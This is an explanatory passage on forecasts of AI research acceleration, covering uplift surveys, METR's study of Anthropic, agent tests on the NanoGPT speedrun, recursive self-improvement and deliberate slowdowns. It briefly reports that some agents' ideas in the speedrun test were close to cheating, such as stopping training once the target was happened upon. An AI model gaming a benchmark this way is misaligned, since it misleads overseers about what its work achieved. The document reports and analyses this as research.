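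The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Anthropic's employee surveys put uplift at 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and at 4 with Mythos Preview, which the company began using internally less than half a year later and released in April 2026. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore grew twelvefold in about seven months, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

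Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo replies that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias had increased. But the first survey's figure was a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the second survey's was a geometric mean. Part of the growth could come from that difference.

Measurements of the present uplift also differ. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. If uplift had been 1.04 in August 2026, Kokotajlo's other inputs would put the arrival of the automated coder in 2030.

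METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used an experiment, rather than people's impressions, to measure how much a newer model speeds up a research task. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

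This pilot compared two models, so we can't tell from it how much either helps compared with having no AI. If Opus 4.6 made programmers 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, and the gain from AI would have more than tripled, from 50% to 170%. But the pilot used a single task whose result was easy to measure, and AI probably helps less when the goal is vague.

### Does a large speed-up make programmers replaceable?

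A more basic objection, from a reader of the August forecast, is that a company could become 20 times as fast with AI and still produce nothing without its programmers.

Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much a computer gains from extra processors, shows how this could happen. Suppose AI does 95% of a programmer's work instantly and can't do the other 5% at all. She is now 20 times as fast, because only a twentieth of her work is left. If her company had to give up either its AI or its programmers, it would keep the programmers, because without them it would finish no programs, and losing the AI would only return it to its old speed. So this AI wouldn't be an automated coder, despite an uplift of 20.

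In its full model, the group deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. The forecasters consider it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important part of the work. They are probably right in the long run, but the date depends on how long the last few tasks take to automate, and we can infer little about that from today's uplift.

Asking companies what they would give up is a more direct test. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. To count as an automated coder, the agents would have to be worth giving up all of the team's programmers. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer working with a model from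 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) ("OpenAI revealed that its AI agents already complete almost half of research tasks"). These choices were all hypothetical.

### From the automated coder to AGI

The AI Futures Project's full forecast combines uplift with time horizons and revenue. For revenue, the forecasters guess how much a leading AI company would earn when it first had an automated coder, then estimate when it will earn that much. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or roughly tenfold a year, but they expect growth to slow and assume a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

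All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and all three use the same estimates of how fast AI is improving. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results beforehand.

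They also adjusted the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead thought its probabilities of an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too high, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had also moved the date from the group's previous model for a similar milestone, from December 2028 to 2030, and in August he still thought the later date looked more accurate.

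By November the August forecast was out of date, because the group had moved its median to 2027 for an AI able to replace a company's researchers, which is a later milestone than the automated coder. Zvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. But if nobody slows the work down, he would be surprised if AI weren't at least close to that level by the end of 2028.

The group expects AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks, to come later still, but is very unsure how much later. When Halstead adjusted the model in August, he allowed for the possibility that unexpected delays would make the gap between the automated coder and AGI at least six months. He also capped the gap at two, five or ten years in most of his simulations and left it uncapped in the rest. The August model left out the possibility that AI would shorten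 the gap by speeding up chip design.

Neither time horizons in software nor coding uplift measures physical skill, so a forecast for HLMI also needs evidence from robots.

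## What could speed progress up or slow it down?

AI already helps build better AI, and at one leading company this help has probably come close to doubling the pace of progress. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Shortages of chips, electricity or data could slow progress. Companies and governments could also slow it on purpose, but the delays companies have announced so far are short.

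### The feedback loop

Researchers at AI companies look for ways to get a better model from the same amount of computing. When they find one, the next model is more useful to them, so they may find the next improvement sooner. If this process went far enough, an AI system would design and build its own successor without human help, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. The company wrote in 2026 that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable.

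Improvements get harder to find because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Using AI to help build better AI speeds up progress only if that help grows faster than the difficulty.

Suppose researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of AI, and every doubling makes them twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research, they finish it in 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months. If it takes three times as much research, they need 12 × 3 / 2 = 18 months.

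| Doubling | Research needed grows 1.5-fold each time | Research needed grows threefold each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 27 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 41 months |
| 5 | 4 months | 61 months |
| Total | About 3 years | About 13 years |

Progress speeds up in one column and slows down in the other, even though AI helps equally in both. The pace would stay the same if each doubling took exactly twice as much research as the last.

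With 1.5-fold growth, the total time never exceeds 48 months, no matter how many doublings you add. Nothing physical can double without limit in four years, so some other shortage would have to end the acceleration. Progress could still be very fast before then. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which progress that would take many years at the current rate takes only months.

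METR (2026) describes the difficulty with a formula based on the work of the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of AI, R is the amount of research, and β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before. The columns in the table therefore correspond to β values of about 0.6 and 1.6, and the break-even value is 1.

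### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI"). The data included test scores for unreleased models and figures on training and computing power. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

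METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of this number. If the pace has doubled, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 of the old pace, so AI's help alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. The figure falls to about 1.24 if the pace has risen only 1.3-fold.

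Other things can make a company's scores jump. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period, or made an unusually large increase in computing power that it couldn't repeat. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The catch-up explanation fits the released models fairly well, since most of the change came with Mythos. But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it doesn't fit when the unreleased models are included, because they kept improving at the faster rate.

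METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But Epoch AI found that growth on its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's recent acceleration therefore seems to add to an earlier one. That earlier acceleration also shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research.

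Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a programmer who works 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run to finish.

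Measures of output have a similar problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as before they had coding agents, but that the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher achieves. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

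Outsiders can't properly check METR's main finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the roughly 100 pages it wrote. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the evidence would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models. It also criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports, so it wasn't just repeating the company's account.

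The finding also covers only well-specified tasks. Naam found much slower gains in real work at OpenAI, but he mostly left Anthropic out of his comparison because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

### What agents achieve without people

Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR tested what agents can do alone by giving them a program that people had already spent almost two years improving.

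The program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six agents a version that took 85.56 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve their scores, but the gains disappeared when METR ran the programs again. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, saving little more than a second, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster.

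METR summarised the results with a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, costing roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. On that basis, the agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could achieve each 1% for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400.

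The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the others were close to cheating, such as stopping training as soon as the model happened to reach the target.

These results don't rule out a large speed-up at Anthropic. An agent that can't do much alone may still save a researcher days of programming, and the models Anthropic uses internally are newer than the ones in the test. METR also chose a program that other agents had already helped to improve, which left fewer easy gains.

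The contest also provides a rare measurement of β. The human effort needed for a 1% improvement hardly changed while contestants cut the time from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β of about zero. If the same were true of all AI research, the feedback loop would be very strong. METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range, and its figures for effort rely on interviews with two contestants and a language model's guesses. The contestants said experience hadn't cut the time they needed to find an improvement, because the remaining ideas got scarcer as their tools and intuition got better.

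### Faster progress in pretraining

OpenAI has published a different sign of acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. If the model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of p, its loss on that fragment is log(1/p). Researchers average this over text the model hasn't trained on.

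OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of OpenAI models on the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the recent fall therefore happened within a year.

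OpenAI describes a steep acceleration in 2026, but the philosopher Toby Ord worries that part of it only reflects how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI says it has only a small amount of suitable test data.

OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation. This is quite different from METR's 80% for Anthropic. The companies may have improved for different reasons, but the difference also shows how hard it is to identify the cause of an acceleration, even with internal data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could conceivably produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, though he acknowledges that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

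Pretraining loss doesn't capture later training, which has produced some of the largest gains. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal") reports:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
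| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher on the index because OpenAI had trained them to reason before answering.

### Chips, electricity and running costs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than greater computing power has. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that were the most capable of their time, with under 10^26 FLOP. A data center the size of Colossus 2, running at full speed, could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than 13 hours.

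A chip shortage would therefore probably affect experiments before it affected the final training run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test many ideas to find one that works. The agents that help them also need chips and memory, since a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes before it processes any input.

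Electricity limits the building of new data centres more than the training of any one model. Those 13 hours at Colossus 2 would use about 12 gigawatt-hours, or roughly one forty-thousandth of what the world's data centres used in 2025. But a second site of the same size would need another 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a company can't get that much power quickly. Better algorithms help here too, because halving the computing a model needs also roughly halves the electricity it needs.

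Running costs could slow progress even if there are enough chips. Ord points out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do, they become less competitive with people. So far this doesn't seem to be happening. Redwood Research estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. At a 50% success rate, a company needs two attempts on average, which brings the cost to about 6%, plus the cost of checking which attempt worked.

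### Data, experiments and missing ideas

Training text can't keep growing as fast as it did between GPT-3 and Llama 3. Another 50-fold increase would take 750 trillion fragments, probably more usable text than people have ever made public. Developers can partly replace new text with tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, by training a model on its own successful attempts. They can't replace a record of how an experienced nurse calms a frightened patient this way, so a data shortage is more likely to hold back progress in some kinds of work than to stop it everywhere.

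Experiments take time and money, however clever the researcher is. They accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs, partly because the agents ran more experiments than they needed. A single NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes, but developers may have to spend millions of dollars to find out whether a pretraining idea works in a leading model. If a ten-week project includes six weeks of waiting for results, AI that did everything else instantly would only cut it to six weeks, making it 1.7 times as fast.

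AI could reduce the time spent waiting for experiments by choosing them better. Sherburn's tests suggest that it already does on some well-defined problems. Computing power isn't always the limit, either. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one NanoGPT contestant told METR.

The lack of a key idea could slow progress the most. If the majority in the AAAI survey was right about scaling, more chips and text won't be enough to produce AGI. Agents that mostly adjust settings may not find the missing idea, which could be a way for models to learn continually without forgetting. But AI has found new ideas in mathematics, and even AI that can't come up with new ideas lets researchers test more of their own, which is likely to help them find the missing one sooner.

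METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that a lack of algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of what limits progress changed several times during the study.

### Deliberate delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying the company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and make the model better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as intended. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable.

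Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or see when pretraining starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to sell shares. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Meanwhile, the company released two new models in November.

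The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, researchers can use the extra weeks to improve the postponed model's design, and other companies keep working.

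If a company's nearest rival is three months behind, stopping alone would delay the first dangerous system by only about three months, even if the company never resumed. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. So a halt by every American company would delay such a system by about a year at most, unless China slowed down too.

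This is why Lifland argues for an international agreement. He thinks it will take many years to make very capable AI safe, so he wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. In September he called for a slower pace instead. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, did not.

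OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss and not train below each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that developers could get around such a limit by doing more of the later training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. By OpenAI's figures, a limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

### What is feasible and what will happen

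The AI Futures Project forecasts how fast the technology would advance if nobody deliberately slowed the work down. The actual pace also depends on politics, so someone planning a career or a pension needs to consider both.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI can replace a company's researchers by the end of 2028 if development goes as fast as it can. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that governments will impose a serious slowdown, which would cut the 60% to 20%. Her overall forecast is then:

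(0.7 × 60%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 48%

Another forecaster could agree with her completely about the technology but think a slowdown is 80% likely, which would make his overall forecast 28%. The difference between her 48% and his 28% would come entirely from their views about governments, though someone who saw only those two numbers might think they disagreed about AI.

People may also respond to the forecast itself. If an early date leads governments to impose a slowdown and the machine arrives ten years after that date, the forecaster may still have been right about what was technically feasible.
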